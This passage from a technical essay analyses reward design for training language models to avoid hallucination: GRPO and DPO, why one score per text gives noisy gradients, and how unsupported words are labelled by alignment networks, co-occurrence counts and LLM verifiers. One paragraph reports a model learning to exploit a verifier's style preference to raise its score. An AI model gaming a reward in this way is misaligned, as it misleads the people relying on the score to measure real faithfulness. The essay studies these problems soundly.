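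Rewarding only the share of supported claims didn't shorten the answers, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to, based on earlier work. The 1 they added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero may be part of the reason, because an answer whose only claim is correct earns 1/2, while one with fifty claims, all correct, earns 50/51.

Chen and colleagues achieved most of the gain in factual accuracy without GRPO, by training the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. DPO brought the supported share to 67.8%, almost the same as GRPO, but the judge preferred the DPO model's answers in only 37.8% of comparisons. The advantage of GRPO's online reward was that it kept the answers useful.

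The evaluation used different language models from the training, so the generator is less likely to have merely adapted to one verifier. However, training and evaluation both relied on the VeriScore procedure, and no human checked the answers. Even at 68.1%, an average answer contained about eleven unsupported claims. VeriScore produces a separate verdict on each claim, but the reward uses only the totals.

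*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) argues for a much simpler score, which is 1 if retrieved evidence supports all the information in a response and 0 otherwise. It claims that a binary reward gives a less noisy signal than a graded one. Padding also brings no benefit, since ten additional true statements can't make up for a false one. A penalty for moving away from the original model is meant to preserve its good answers, and on short questions the model can avoid a 0 by admitting that it doesn't know. However, a long answer with one wrong date gets the same 0 as an entirely invented one.

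Both designs are still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the VeriScore reward, with its terms for detail and relevance, and the binary reward as reinforcement learning baselines for the factuality of long answers.

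## Why one score for a whole text teaches little about a few wrong words

Rebuffel and colleagues argued in 2021 that instance-level rewards can lead to "a loss of signal because divergences occur at the word level". They were discussing BLEU and PARENT, which have other defects, but their argument applies to any reward that scores a whole text. If they are right, even a reward that correctly counted every unsupported word would teach the generator poorly, because the generator would receive only one number for the whole text.

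A single reward pushes the probabilities of all the words in a text in the same direction. Only a few of those words caused a low reward, so most of the pushes are undeserved. It is disputed whether this makes the generator learn slowly or learn the wrong thing.

### Five wrong words in two hundred

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, five of them unsupported, and an advantage of −0.58, the value from the earlier group of eight texts with two faithful ones. Writing $g_t$ for $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$, its update is

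$$-0.58\,\Big(\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{5 wrong}} g_t \;+\; \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{195 others}} g_t\Big).$$

The second sum has 39 times as many terms as the first. In *BALTO*, Li and colleagues split the update similarly and conclude that the undeserved penalty can outweigh the deserved one.

Counting terms exaggerates the problem, because the terms differ in size. The update changes a word's logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) in proportion to $A(1-p)$, where $A$ is the word's advantage and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. For the same advantage, the logit of a word with a probability of 0.2 changes 80 times as much as that of a word with a probability of 0.99. Many of the 195 correct tokens are function words or the second half of a name, which are almost certain in context, so their logits change little.

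Measurements fit this picture. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports that the gradient of all the model's parameters grows roughly in proportion to $1-p$. In an experiment on reasoning models in *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), tokens with probabilities below 0.2 produced a gradient about four times as long as the full one, and tokens above 0.8 one half as long. (A part can be longer than the whole because the parts partly cancel.)

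So the confident words are fairly safe, but the supported facts may not be, because a model is often least certain where it has to choose a name or a number. If it gives the supported "2012" and the unsupported "1992" a probability of 0.4 each, a negative advantage pushes both down equally hard.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how penalising incorrect answers affects the likelihood of correct ones. They gave maths problems to three small models, sampled eight answers per problem and kept the problems with both correct and incorrect answers. For each problem, they made a single GRPO update from the original parameters and measured how much more likely the correct answers became. The correct answers barely gained likelihood on some problems and became less likely on others. When the researchers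 removed this penalty by setting all negative advantages to zero, the gains were much larger, often by several times.

The smallest gains came on problems where the incorrect answers were nearly right, such as a correct result in the wrong format. Penalizing those answers also penalized the steps they shared with the correct ones. Deng and colleagues didn't study faithfulness, but a faithful and a hallucinated answer to the same question probably share even more of their words.

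Penalties are still useful, since training without any negative advantages lowered average performance by 1.3% compared with ordinary GRPO. Weakening the penalty only for the tokens that did the most damage to the correct answers improved on GRPO in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. This is good evidence that treating every token of a bad text alike makes training less effective.

### Why the undeserved pushes cancel on average

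A serious objection to the argument so far is that the policy gradient is unbiased, so averaging it over enough samples gives the gradient of the expected reward. For example, "track" may lose probability in one sample because the text also contains a wrong year, then gain probability in another sample where the model leaves out the year.

The cancellation follows from the identity that justifies baselines. Let the reward be the share of supported words, $r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k c_k$, where $c_k$ is 1 if word $k$ is supported by the source and 0 if not. Word $t$ receives the update $r\,g_t$, which contains a piece $c_k g_t$ for every word $k$ in the text. If word $k$ comes before word $t$, then $c_k$ is already fixed when the model chooses word $t$, and

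$$\mathbb{E}[c_k\, g_t \mid y_{<t}] = c_k\, \mathbb{E}[g_t \mid y_{<t}] = 0.$$

Earlier mistakes therefore have no effect on average, and neither do later words that don't depend on word $t$. If a later word does depend on word $t$, the remaining effect is real, and the model ought to learn it.

An instance-level reward can discourage a word that leads to an error later in the text. Once a model has written "kian emadi (born", a date has to follow, but the table has none. Penalizing only "29 july 1992" doesn't discourage the model from writing "born". With one reward for the whole text, "born" loses probability over many samples because texts that contain it tend to end up with an invented date. A word-level reward can have the same effect if each word's advantage includes the penalties of the words after it, but not if each word's label is used directly as its advantage.

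The problem with using one score for a whole text is variance, not bias. The gradient estimate is right on average, but estimates from a limited number of samples scatter around that average. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trace this scatter to two causes in *The Optimal Token Baseline*. First, a text's gradient is a sum over its words, and the variance of that sum grows with length, as in a random walk. Second, the final reward multiplies the whole sum, so any noise in the reward affects every word.

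### A text of 101 independent words

In a toy case, a text has 101 words, each independently wrong with probability $q = 0.03$. The reward is the share of correct words, so one wrong word lowers it by 1/101. How easily can training detect the effect of that one word?

The other 100 words also change the reward from sample to sample. The number of wrong words among them has a standard deviation of

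$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.03 \times 0.97} \approx 1.7.$$

The reward therefore typically moves by 1.7/101 for reasons unrelated to the word, which is 1.7 times as much as it moves when that word is wrong. This ratio grows with the square root of the text's length, so it is 3.4 for a text of 401 words.

The cost in samples follows from the gradient itself. Let $X_j$ be 1 if word $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let the model have one adjustable parameter per word, the log-odds of getting it wrong. The derivative of the log-probability is then $X_j - q$. With the average reward as the baseline, the update for word $j$ is

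$$-\frac{1}{n}\Big[(X_j - q)^2 + (X_j - q)\sum_{k \neq j}(X_k - q)\Big].$$

The first term is what a reward for word $j$ alone would produce. Leaving aside the common factor $-1/n$, it has a mean of $q(1-q) = 0.029$ and a standard deviation of 0.160. It is already noisy because wrong words are rare. The second term comes from the other 100 words. It averages zero, consistent with the objection, but its standard deviation is 0.291, ten times the first term's mean, which is the signal used for training.

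The variances of the two terms add up to 0.110, compared with 0.026 for the first term alone. An instance-level reward therefore needs about 4.3 times as many samples to estimate the update for a word equally well. The table below shows the same calculation for longer texts.

| Words in the text | Noise from the other words, relative to one wrong word | Samples needed, relative to a word-level reward | Chance that no word is wrong |
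|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 4.6% |
| 401 | 3.4 | 14 | 0.0005% |
| 1,001 | 5.4 | 34 | practically zero |

When errors are rare, the noise is close to the square root of the expected number of other errors in the text. A single reward therefore does worst on long texts from a poor model, and its disadvantage shrinks as training reduces the error rate. If the error rate in the 101-word text falls to 0.3%, the factor of 4.3 drops to 1.3.

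In real texts, unlike in this toy case, errors cluster, since an invented date takes up several tokens and some answers contain many errors while others have none. This is why about a third of the untrained model's answers in the FinLLM-Eval test were clean, far more than one would expect from the last column. A real model also shares its parameters across words and texts, so it can learn from thousands of biographies at once not to invent nationalities, and each update averages over many tokens. More samples reduce the noise, so the toy case measures how much extra computation a single score requires.

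Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of this point. They consider a fixed collection of texts or other sequences of decisions. Only the total reward of each sequence is known, and it is the sum of the rewards for the steps. A regression can recover the step rewards by finding values whose sums match the totals. For biographies, the regression would show that texts with "british" score lower whenever the table has no row for nationality. An algorithm that needs a reward at every step can then use these estimates. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from totals is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the length.

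Those factors can be large. In their bound, the error grows with the length to the power 1.5 and falls with the square root of the number of texts, so keeping the error constant takes a number of texts that grows with the cube of the length. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the number needed in practice may be far lower. The collection must also cover the situations that the trained model will encounter. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves a gap between the two kinds of supervision for training a verifier. For a chain of $n$ steps, training with labels only for final outcomes requires about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as training with labels for each step. The thesis reports a measured factor of 6.7 for 20 steps. The two results are compatible, because $n/\ln n$ is a modest polynomial factor, but needing 6.7 times as many examples is still a substantial difference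 in practice.

### Groups in which every text gets the same score

So far the reward has been the share of correct words. An all-or-nothing reward, which is 0 for any text with a hallucination, adds noise and also discards information.

With GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a group whose texts all get the same reward. The 101-word text has a 4.6% chance of being entirely correct. If we round this to 0.05 for each of eight samples, the chance that none is faithful is $0.95^8$, or about 66%. About two thirds of the groups therefore produce no update, even though every text in them is mostly correct and the checker may have identified exactly which words are wrong.

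The remaining third of groups usually contain one faithful text each. That text gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven others get −0.38 each, so the model learns mainly by imitating its rare successes. A group of 32 would lack a faithful text only 19% of the time, but it would take four times as much work to generate and check.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give the general formula. For a group of $G$ texts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of no update is

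$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

Using the average success rate in this formula underestimates the share of wasted groups, because prompts differ in difficulty and the formula is convex in $p$. Nie and colleagues found an average success rate of 0.325 for a nine-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. For groups of two, the formula then gives 56% wasted groups, but the actual share was 90%, because the model always failed on more than half of the problems and always succeeded on another 22.5%. In a logged training run with groups of four, 69% of the 800 groups gave no update.

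A lack of signal can severely limit learning, but a moderate increase in sampling may be enough to fix it. With groups of four, GRPO raised accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%. When Nie and colleagues replaced the comparison within the group with a fixed advantage of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, accuracy reached 73.8%. With groups of eight, ordinary GRPO reached 81.7%, and the fixed advantages added only four points.

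Another remedy is to discard groups whose texts all receive the same reward, as the GRPO variant DAPO does according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). At a success rate of 0.05, this requires generating about three groups for each useful one. The fixed advantage avoids the extra generation, but when a group contains no faithful text, it penalizes every word of all eight texts, including supported words. This adds more undeserved penalties, though they still cancel on average.

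How often this problem arises depends on the starting model. In the FinLLM-Eval test, 34.6% of answers were clean. At that rate, a group of eight answers would contain no clean one only about 3% of the time if all questions were equally hard. Because questions vary in difficulty, the true figure is probably higher, but it is unlikely to approach 66%. All-or-nothing rewards are most wasteful for long answers or weak models, because completely faithful texts are rare in those cases.

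### What graded rewards and value models repair

A graded reward, such as the share of supported claims, largely solves the problem of equal scores. In the toy case, fewer than one in ten thousand groups have the same number of wrong words in all eight texts. The model can learn from the difference between two wrong words and five, even if it never produces a perfect text. The noise from the other words remains, since the score still doesn't show which words were wrong.

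GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates another difficulty for graded rewards, because it removes the size of the difference between texts. If seven texts have three wrong words each and the eighth has four, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only hallucinated text and the other seven were perfect. The penalty is just as large if the checker miscounted and the fourth error wasn't real.

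A graded reward isn't always better in practice, possibly because the checker makes mistakes. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* compares its all-or-nothing reward with the graded VeriScore reward on Qwen3-8B. In long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 40.6% with the graded one. In short answers, where the model could also say it didn't know, the share of incorrect answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 42.3% with the graded one. A judge's rating of general answers hardly changed with the all-or-nothing reward (from 54.7 to 53.9), but dropped to 42.2 with the graded one.

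The two rewards differ in more than their scale. VeriScore gives credit only for claims that the evidence supports, while the all-or-nothing reward is 0 only if the verifier finds a contradiction. An answer for which the search found nothing relevant therefore gets a 1, so full marks are more common than they would be under the strict definition of faithfulness. A closer comparison used the same verifier to rate answers from 0 to 10, and the model learned to exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles. A coarse score that is harder to exploit can evidently beat a finer one, even though it carries less information per text. The risk of exploitation also applies to word-level rewards, which require many more judgements from the checker.

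A value model like PPO's addresses the noise from other words, because a word's advantage becomes the change in expected reward from adding that word. In the toy case, a perfect value model would remove this noise completely. Its estimate would fall by 0.97/101 after a wrong word and rise by 0.03/101 after a correct one, whatever the rest of the text contained, so the single reward per text would in effect become a reward per word.

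To do this, however, the value model must detect a wrong word as soon as it appears, which requires checking it against the source. This is the same task as labelling words, except that the value model has to learn it from the noisy total scores. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that the value networks in PPO assign credit poorly in practice. It replaces their estimates with the average reward of several completions that the generator samples from an intermediate point in the text. This gave better results than PPO on several maths tasks.

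But measuring a small effect by sampling takes many completions. To estimate the effect of one wrong word near the start of the 101-word text, we would compare the average reward of completions that start just before the word with that of completions that start just after it. The noise in each completion's reward is about 1.7 times the effect, so we would need about two dozen completions on each side to reduce the uncertainty of the comparison to half the effect. A method that can already identify which words the source supports doesn't need these completions.

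Better baselines can also reduce the noise without word labels. Li, Xu and colleagues calculate a separate baseline for each position in the text, as a weighted average of the rewards in the group:

$$B_t = \frac{\sum_i G_t^{(i)}\, W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}}.$$

Here $G_t^{(i)}$ is the reward that text $i$ receives from position $t$ onwards, and $W_t^{(i)}$ is the sum of the squared gradients of its words so far, which the method approximates from the model's probabilities. Texts with large gradients contribute most to the noise, so they count most in the baseline. In tests on reasoning tasks, groups of four with this baseline matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. Some of the variance in ordinary training is therefore avoidable even with one score per text. But these baselines depend on a word's position and the model's confidence, so if the model is equally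 confident in two words at the same position, they get the same treatment whether or not the source supports them.

### What the theorems establish

Two of the papers on finer rewards back the loss-of-signal argument with theorems. Li and Ng use theirs to motivate FSPO, their method of scoring each sentence of a model's reasoning. They consider a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, without a baseline. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, and $v$ the gradient of its log-probability, the update is $v$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise. Its mean is $pv$ and its variance is

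$$p\,\lVert v\rVert^2 - p^2\,\lVert v\rVert^2 = p(1-p)\,\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

When $p$ is small, this variance is high relative to the mean, as their proof shows. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. They state that the variance itself is extremely high, which is wrong if taken literally, because $p(1-p)$ approaches zero along with $p$ and is highest at $p = 0.5$.

| Chance of a correct answer | Variance factor $p(1-p)$ | Standard deviation divided by mean |
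|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 9.9 |

The distinction matters because high reward variance isn't bad in itself. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that GRPO's gradient is largest when $p(1-p)$ peaks, since the group then contains the clearest contrast between good and bad texts. Li and Ng's result correctly describes how rare successes slow learning, but it would apply equally to one-word answers. It therefore supports the case against all-or-nothing rewards and doesn't address how errors are spread within a text.

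Another of their theorems concerns a model that always gives the same wrong answer. It never receives a reward, so its gradient is zero and training doesn't move it towards a correct answer. This is the extreme case of a group without signal. Li and Ng argue that scoring single sentences avoids this problem, because a false sentence is penalized even if every answer in the group is wrong. This helps if the model is nearly certain of its error. If it gives a wrong word a probability of $p = 0.99$, each penalty changes the word's logit in proportion to $1-p = 0.01$, and these small changes add up. If the model is completely certain, $1-p$ is zero, so a word-level penalty has no effect either.

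Li and colleagues prove two theorems for *BALTO*, which gives each unsupported token an advantage of −1, divides an equal positive total among the supported factual tokens, and gives all other tokens zero. The first theorem compares the variance of this update with that of GRPO under an all-or-nothing reward. It assumes that all token gradients have the same variance and that their average correlation isn't negative. Let $T$ be the length of the text, $N^-$ the number of unsupported tokens, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of one token's gradient.

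GRPO multiplies all $T$ gradients by the same advantage, whose square averages 1, so its variance is at least $T\sigma^2$. The absolute values of *BALTO*'s advantages add up to at most $2N^-$, which limits its variance to $4(N^-)^2\sigma^2$ even if all the gradients are perfectly correlated. *BALTO* therefore has the lower variance whenever

$$4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big] < T.$$

A text of 200 tokens with five wrong ones meets this condition, since 4 × 5² is 100, which is less than 200. But if the share of wrong tokens stays the same, the left side grows with the square of the length. At the 2.77% that Li and colleagues measured on FinLLM-Eval, the condition fails beyond about 325 tokens. It fails at shorter lengths if the share varies between answers, because the average of a square exceeds the square of the average. The theorem gives no guarantee for long answers, where the toy case suggests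 that finer rewards help most.

*BALTO* may still have the lower variance when the condition fails, because the limit assumes the worst possible correlations between the tokens' gradients. If the gradients were independent, a 400-token answer with 11 unsupported and 200 supported factual tokens would have a variance of about $12\sigma^2$ under *BALTO* and $400\sigma^2$ under GRPO. The actual correlations probably lie between independence and the worst case.

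Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a small share of wrong tokens doesn't guarantee the condition. They add that the theorem covers only the variation among texts with the same reward and the same pattern of labels, and that it leaves out clipping and division by length. GRPO divides by all the tokens and *BALTO* only by the factual ones, so if a quarter of the tokens are factual, the difference in division alone reduces *BALTO*'s advantage in variance by a factor of 16.

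A more basic limitation is that the theorem compares raw variances, when the relevant quantity is the noise relative to the useful signal. Multiplying every advantage by 0.1 would reduce the variance a hundredfold, but it would also shrink the useful part of the update, and the model would learn no faster. The factor of 4.3 in the toy case measures the relative noise.

The second theorem concerns GRPO when faithful texts are very rare or very common, again with an all-or-nothing reward. If $p$ is the share of faithful texts, the average update is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which vanishes as $p$ approaches 0. This is the same shortage of signal as before, and a graded reward would largely avoid it. As $p$ approaches 1, the advantage of a hallucinated text, $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, goes to minus infinity. Li and colleagues conclude that a single rare mistake can trigger an unlimited penalty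 and destabilize the model.

That can't happen with groups of ordinary size, because GRPO uses the group's mean and standard deviation instead of the true success rate in the formula. As *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) explains, the advantage under a two-valued reward depends only on the numbers of good and bad texts in the group. The largest penalty for one bad text among eight is $\sqrt{7}$ (about 2.65), and a penalty of 100 would require a group of 10,001 texts. In the variant Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, the largest penalty in a group of eight is 0.875. Under the theorem's formula, the average update also shrinks as $p$ approaches 1.

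A penalty of 2.65 on every token of a mostly correct text is still harsh, but *BALTO*'s advantages can be larger. The proof that they stay between −1 and 1 assumes that supported tokens far outnumber unsupported ones. In an answer with ten unsupported tokens and two supported ones, each supported token would receive an advantage of +5.

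## How individual words are labelled as supported or unsupported

Training can penalize "british" and leave "track" alone only if the words are first labelled by whether the table supports them. People can do this well but slowly. In *Generation Challenges*, Thomson and Reiter (2021) had three workers mark the factual errors in computer-written basketball reports. Each worker needed 20 to 30 minutes for a text of about 300 words, and each text cost about $30 in total. Reinforcement learning samples many thousands of texts, so a program has to produce the labels.

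PARENT-T looks up each word in the source, so it marks "cyclist" and "is" as unsupported along with "british". A usable method has to accept "cyclist" while still rejecting words the source doesn't support.

### Matching each word to a table entry

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2018), in *Bootstrapping Generators from Noisy Data*, trained a network to find the table entry that each word of a biography expresses. The training data paired each biography with its table but had no labels for individual words, so the network learned the links between words and entries from the pairs alone.

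One example is the film-maker Robert Flaherty. His table names his wife, so "married to Frances" should match the entry for his spouse. The table doesn't give the date of the marriage, so "from 1914" should match nothing.

One network reads each entry, name and value together, and turns it into a vector $p_i$. Another reads the sentence in both directions and produces a vector $w_t$ for each word, which therefore also depends on the word's neighbours. The dot product $p_i \cdot w_t$ measures how similar an entry and a word are. Each word counts only with its best entry, and the sum over all words measures how well a sentence $s$ fits a table $P$:

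$$S(P, s) = \sum_{t=1}^{|s|} \max_i \; p_i \cdot w_t.$$

Training compares each true pair with two false ones. One combines the table with a sentence $s'$ from another biography, and the other combines the sentence with someone else's table $P'$. The loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; S(P, s') - S(P, s) + 1\big) + \max\big(0,\; S(P', s) - S(P, s) + 1\big),$$

which is zero once the true pair scores at least 1 higher than both false ones. If the true pair scores 5 and the table scores 4.5 with the wrong sentence, the first term is 0.5. (The paper prints the differences with the opposite sign, which would push true pairs apart. This must be a misprint, since the accompanying text describes the reverse.)

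After the network is trained, a word counts as supported if its similarity to some table entry exceeds 0.22. To test the network's links between words and entries, two annotators matched the words of 132 sentences to table entries by hand. The usual measure is the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the network's links that are right) and recall (the share of the right links that the network finds). The network scored 0.36, while a baseline that compared ready-made word vectors scored only 0.057. The two annotators agreed with each other at 0.72.

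The network was much better at the task it had trained on, matching sentences with tables. Given the correct match and 14 wrong ones, it ranked the correct one at position 1.31 on average. But it did not reliably identify which words expressed which table entries.

Rebuffel and colleagues blamed the random choice of false pairs for this. Their explanation is plausible because a few typical words are enough to distinguish a footballer's biography from a physicist's, so the loss does little to train the network to get the other words right.

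Training on labelled hallucinations avoids that shortcut. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) also matches each part of the output to its best counterpart in the input. It hides a short span of the output and has the model predict it from the input text. If $c$ is the model's confidence in the best match, the loss is $\max(0,\, c - \gamma_h)$ for a hallucinated span and $\max(0,\, \gamma_f - c)$ for a faithful one, where $\gamma_h$ and $\gamma_f$ are fixed limits. The model must therefore lower its confidence for the specific spans that are wrong, which takes more than recognizing the topic.

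### Counting which words go with which rows

In 2021, Rebuffel and colleagues replaced the learned vectors with counts. Their method first scores the important words of a sentence, meaning its nouns, names, adjectives and numbers. A word $y$ that occurs in a table row $x$ gets a score of 1. For any other word, the score depends on $c$, the number of times the word accompanies that row in the dataset:

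$$\text{align}(y, x) = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{c - m}{M - m}\right)^2 & \text{if } c \ge m, \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } c < m. \end{cases}$$

Here $M$ is the count for the word that accompanies the row most often, and $m$ is a minimum, which Rebuffel and colleagues set to 5. The word's final score is its highest over all rows of the table, and a score above 0.4 counts as support.

Suppose that the word that appears most often with the row "discipline: track" does so 105 times, and that "british" does so 55 times. The score of "british" for this row is $(50/100)^2 = 0.25$, so it counts as unsupported if no other row gives it a higher score. Without the square, its score would be 0.5 and it would count as supported. "british" would need to appear with the row at least 69 times for its squared score to be high enough.

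This example also shows a weakness of counting how often a word and a row occur together. The count can be high because the row implies the word, or merely because the word is common in such biographies. If more of the track cyclists on Wikipedia were British, the count could exceed 69 and the label would change, although Emadi's table would still have no row for nationality.

Words that express one idea should also share a label, since it makes little sense to accept "july" and reject "1992" in the same invented date. Rebuffel and colleagues therefore split each sentence into statements. They use a parser that links every word to the word it depends on, and certain types of link, such as the one between a noun and its adjective, start a new statement. Every word in a statement then gets the average score of the statement's important words. Brackets take the lowest score inside them, and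 a comma or conjunction next to a hallucinated word takes that word's score.

Applied to the Emadi sentence with the counts assumed above, these rules give the following labels.

| Statement | Scores of important words | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| kian emadi | 1 and 1 | 1 | Supported |
| (born 29 july 1992) | All close to 0 | Close to 0 | Unsupported |
| british | 0.25 | 0.25 | Unsupported |
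| is a track cyclist | 1 for "track", unknown for "cyclist" | At least 0.5 | Supported |

The date scores so low because its relative frequency is squared. If "july" appears with a row one twelfth as often as the word that appears with it most, its score is about $(1/12)^2$, or 0.007. The last statement passes even if "cyclist" scores zero, because "track" alone brings the average to 0.5. Averaging helps here, but it could also let an unsupported word pass if it shared a statement with a supported one.

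"Born" isn't an important word and has no score of its own, but it gets the same label as the date that follows, so the penalty for the invented date also applies to "born".

To test the labels, Rebuffel and colleagues asked people to mark the incorrect parts of 300 WikiBio sentences, each from a different table, and compared both methods with these marks. Precision here is the share of words marked by a method that people also marked, and recall is the share of people's marks that the method found.

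| Labels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata | 46.9% | 21.3% | 49.2% | 29.7% |
| Rebuffel and colleagues | 87.5% | 80.6% | 59.8% | 68.7% |

The accuracy, precision and recall figures together imply that people marked about 23% of the words. A program that marked nothing would therefore be about 77% accurate, so 87.5% is a moderate improvement on that baseline, while 46.9% is far worse. The 2018 method's precision of 21.3% is about what random marking would achieve.

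The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata had tuned on longer biographies to link words to entries rather than to find hallucinations. Still, the method clearly mislabels words in the sentence about the golfer Ryan Moore. It marks his middle name and everything from his birth date to the end of the sentence as unsupported, including "golfer" and "pga tour", which are both in his table.

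Even the better method misses two fifths of the unsupported words. Changing the threshold mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Across the three settings that Rebuffel and colleagues report, precision rises from 42.2% to 77.3% while recall falls from 86.7% to 52.9%. Two of those settings have almost the same accuracy (86.0% and 85.8%) but very different recall (74.6% and 52.9%). Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing labels for training, where missing an unsupported word and flagging a supported one have different effects.

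### Language models that mark the smallest wrong part

Counting works when thousands of tables have similar rows. It is harder to apply to questions about a company report, where the source is ordinary prose. Recent methods therefore use a language model as a verifier, since it can process both the report and the answer.

In *BALTO*, Li and colleagues use Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an openly available model. A single prompt gives it the question, the documents and the answer, and tells it to work through these steps:

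1. Extract every statement that contains something checkable, such as a figure, a name, a date or a causal link.
2. Find the corresponding passage in the documents and compare the wording.
3. Judge the statement incorrect if it contradicts the documents or if nothing in them corresponds to it.
4. For each incorrect statement, copy out the smallest piece of text that is wrong.

Suppose an answer claims that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" and only the percentage is wrong. The verifier should return just "11.4%". The tokens of that number get a negative label, and the rest of the claim gets a neutral one because those words are not the error but are still part of a false claim. If the verifier can't isolate the error, every token in the claim gets a negative label. Tokens in supported claims get a positive label, and tokens outside any claim get a neutral one. If a token belongs to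 two overlapping claims, a negative label from either one takes priority.

The verifier returns text, but training requires labels for the exact tokens that the generator produced. A program searches the answer for each piece of returned text. If it finds no exact match, it searches again, ignoring formatting marks, spaces and punctuation. It then looks up which tokens cover the matching characters. Locating the errors adds little work, since the verifier has to reason about them anyway. On 15 samples, it increased checking time by 3%, or 0.12 seconds per sample.

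In their human check of the verifier on 90 samples, Li and colleagues also assessed the steps before and after the judgement of claims.

| Step | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging claims as hallucinated | 81.3% | 92.4% |
| Locating the wrong tokens | 94.6% | 89.8% |

The figures for locating tokens, which look the most impressive, cover only claims that the verifier had correctly judged to be hallucinated, so they leave out errors from the earlier steps. Multiplying the precision of the last two steps gives about 77%, and multiplying the recall of all three gives about 74%. Roughly a quarter of the penalized tokens would therefore be penalized by mistake, and roughly a quarter of the wrong tokens would go unpenalized. These are only estimates from a small sample. They mix rates for claims with rates for tokens and assume that the verifier overlooks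 true and false claims equally often.

Most of the false alarms arise when the verifier judges claims. The prompt may contribute, because it describes the verifier as a strict auditor that should accept a statement only if it "aligns perfectly" with the documents. The verifier could therefore reject a loose but fair paraphrase.

### What wrong labels cost in training

Li and colleagues measured the effect of labelling errors by adding more of them. They trained Qwen3-8B several times on the financial questions of FinLLM-Eval, with different labels each time. Faithfulness is the share of answers with no hallucinated claims. Informativeness is the share of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question. The Q-Score is the product of the two.

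| Labels used in training | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the verifier gives them | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6% |
| 20% of hallucinated tokens missed | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7% |
| 20% of faithful tokens marked as hallucinated | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2% |
| Whole claim marked instead of the smallest wrong part | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6% |

Missing a fifth of the errors lowers the Q-Score only a little, while marking a fifth of the faithful tokens as hallucinated lowers it much more, to slightly below the untrained model's 34.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than missed errors, so negative labels need to be accurate.

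That conclusion is probably right, but the two tests involve very different numbers of tokens. In a 400-token answer with 11 hallucinated tokens and 200 faithful factual ones, missing 20% of the hallucinated tokens removes about two labels, while mislabelling 20% of the faithful ones adds 40. With those 40 added, undeserved penalties outnumber deserved ones by almost four to one, so it is not surprising that training suffers. The experiment doesn't show whether a single false alarm does more harm than a single missed error.

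The verifier makes far fewer false alarms. If it marked 11 tokens in such an answer, two or three would be marked wrongly by the estimate above. However, Li and colleagues mislabelled randomly chosen tokens, whereas a verifier's errors may be systematic. If it rejects every rounded figure, for instance, training will teach the generator to avoid rounding.

The same verifier calculated the faithfulness scores in the table. The experiment therefore measures the effect of labels that differ from the verifier's judgement, but it can't measure the harm caused by the verifier's mistakes.

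Marking whole claims also lowers faithfulness and informativeness. If a claim about revenue gives the wrong percentage, penalizing the whole claim penalizes the word "revenue" too, which discourages the model from discussing revenue at all.

### Detectors trained on human marks

Prompting a language model to find errors leaves it up to the model what counts as an error and where each one begins and ends. Some researchers have instead trained detectors on errors marked by people. Most use *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of almost 18,000 texts that language models wrote from given sources. Annotators highlighted every span that contradicted the source or had no support in it.

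These marks give an independent check on how rare hallucinated words are. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines the test texts of this collection with five other human-marked datasets. In the RAGTruth texts, 3% to 4% of the words are hallucinated on average, close to the 2.77% of tokens that Li and colleagues found with their verifier on financial questions. In biographies that a model wrote from memory, the share is 22.7%.

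In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter detector on these human marks. The detector reads the source and the text, reasons about them and lists the hallucinated spans. Its reward is the F-score of that list. If the list is poor during training, a larger model may comment on the reasoning and ask a guiding question without revealing the answer, and the detector tries again. After training, the detector answers once, without the larger model's help.

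The table compares it with two general-purpose OpenAI models from 2025, which received only instructions, and with *LettuceDetect* (2025), a lightweight classifier that labels each token directly. Precision and recall are based on the number of characters that a detector's spans share with the spans marked by humans.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
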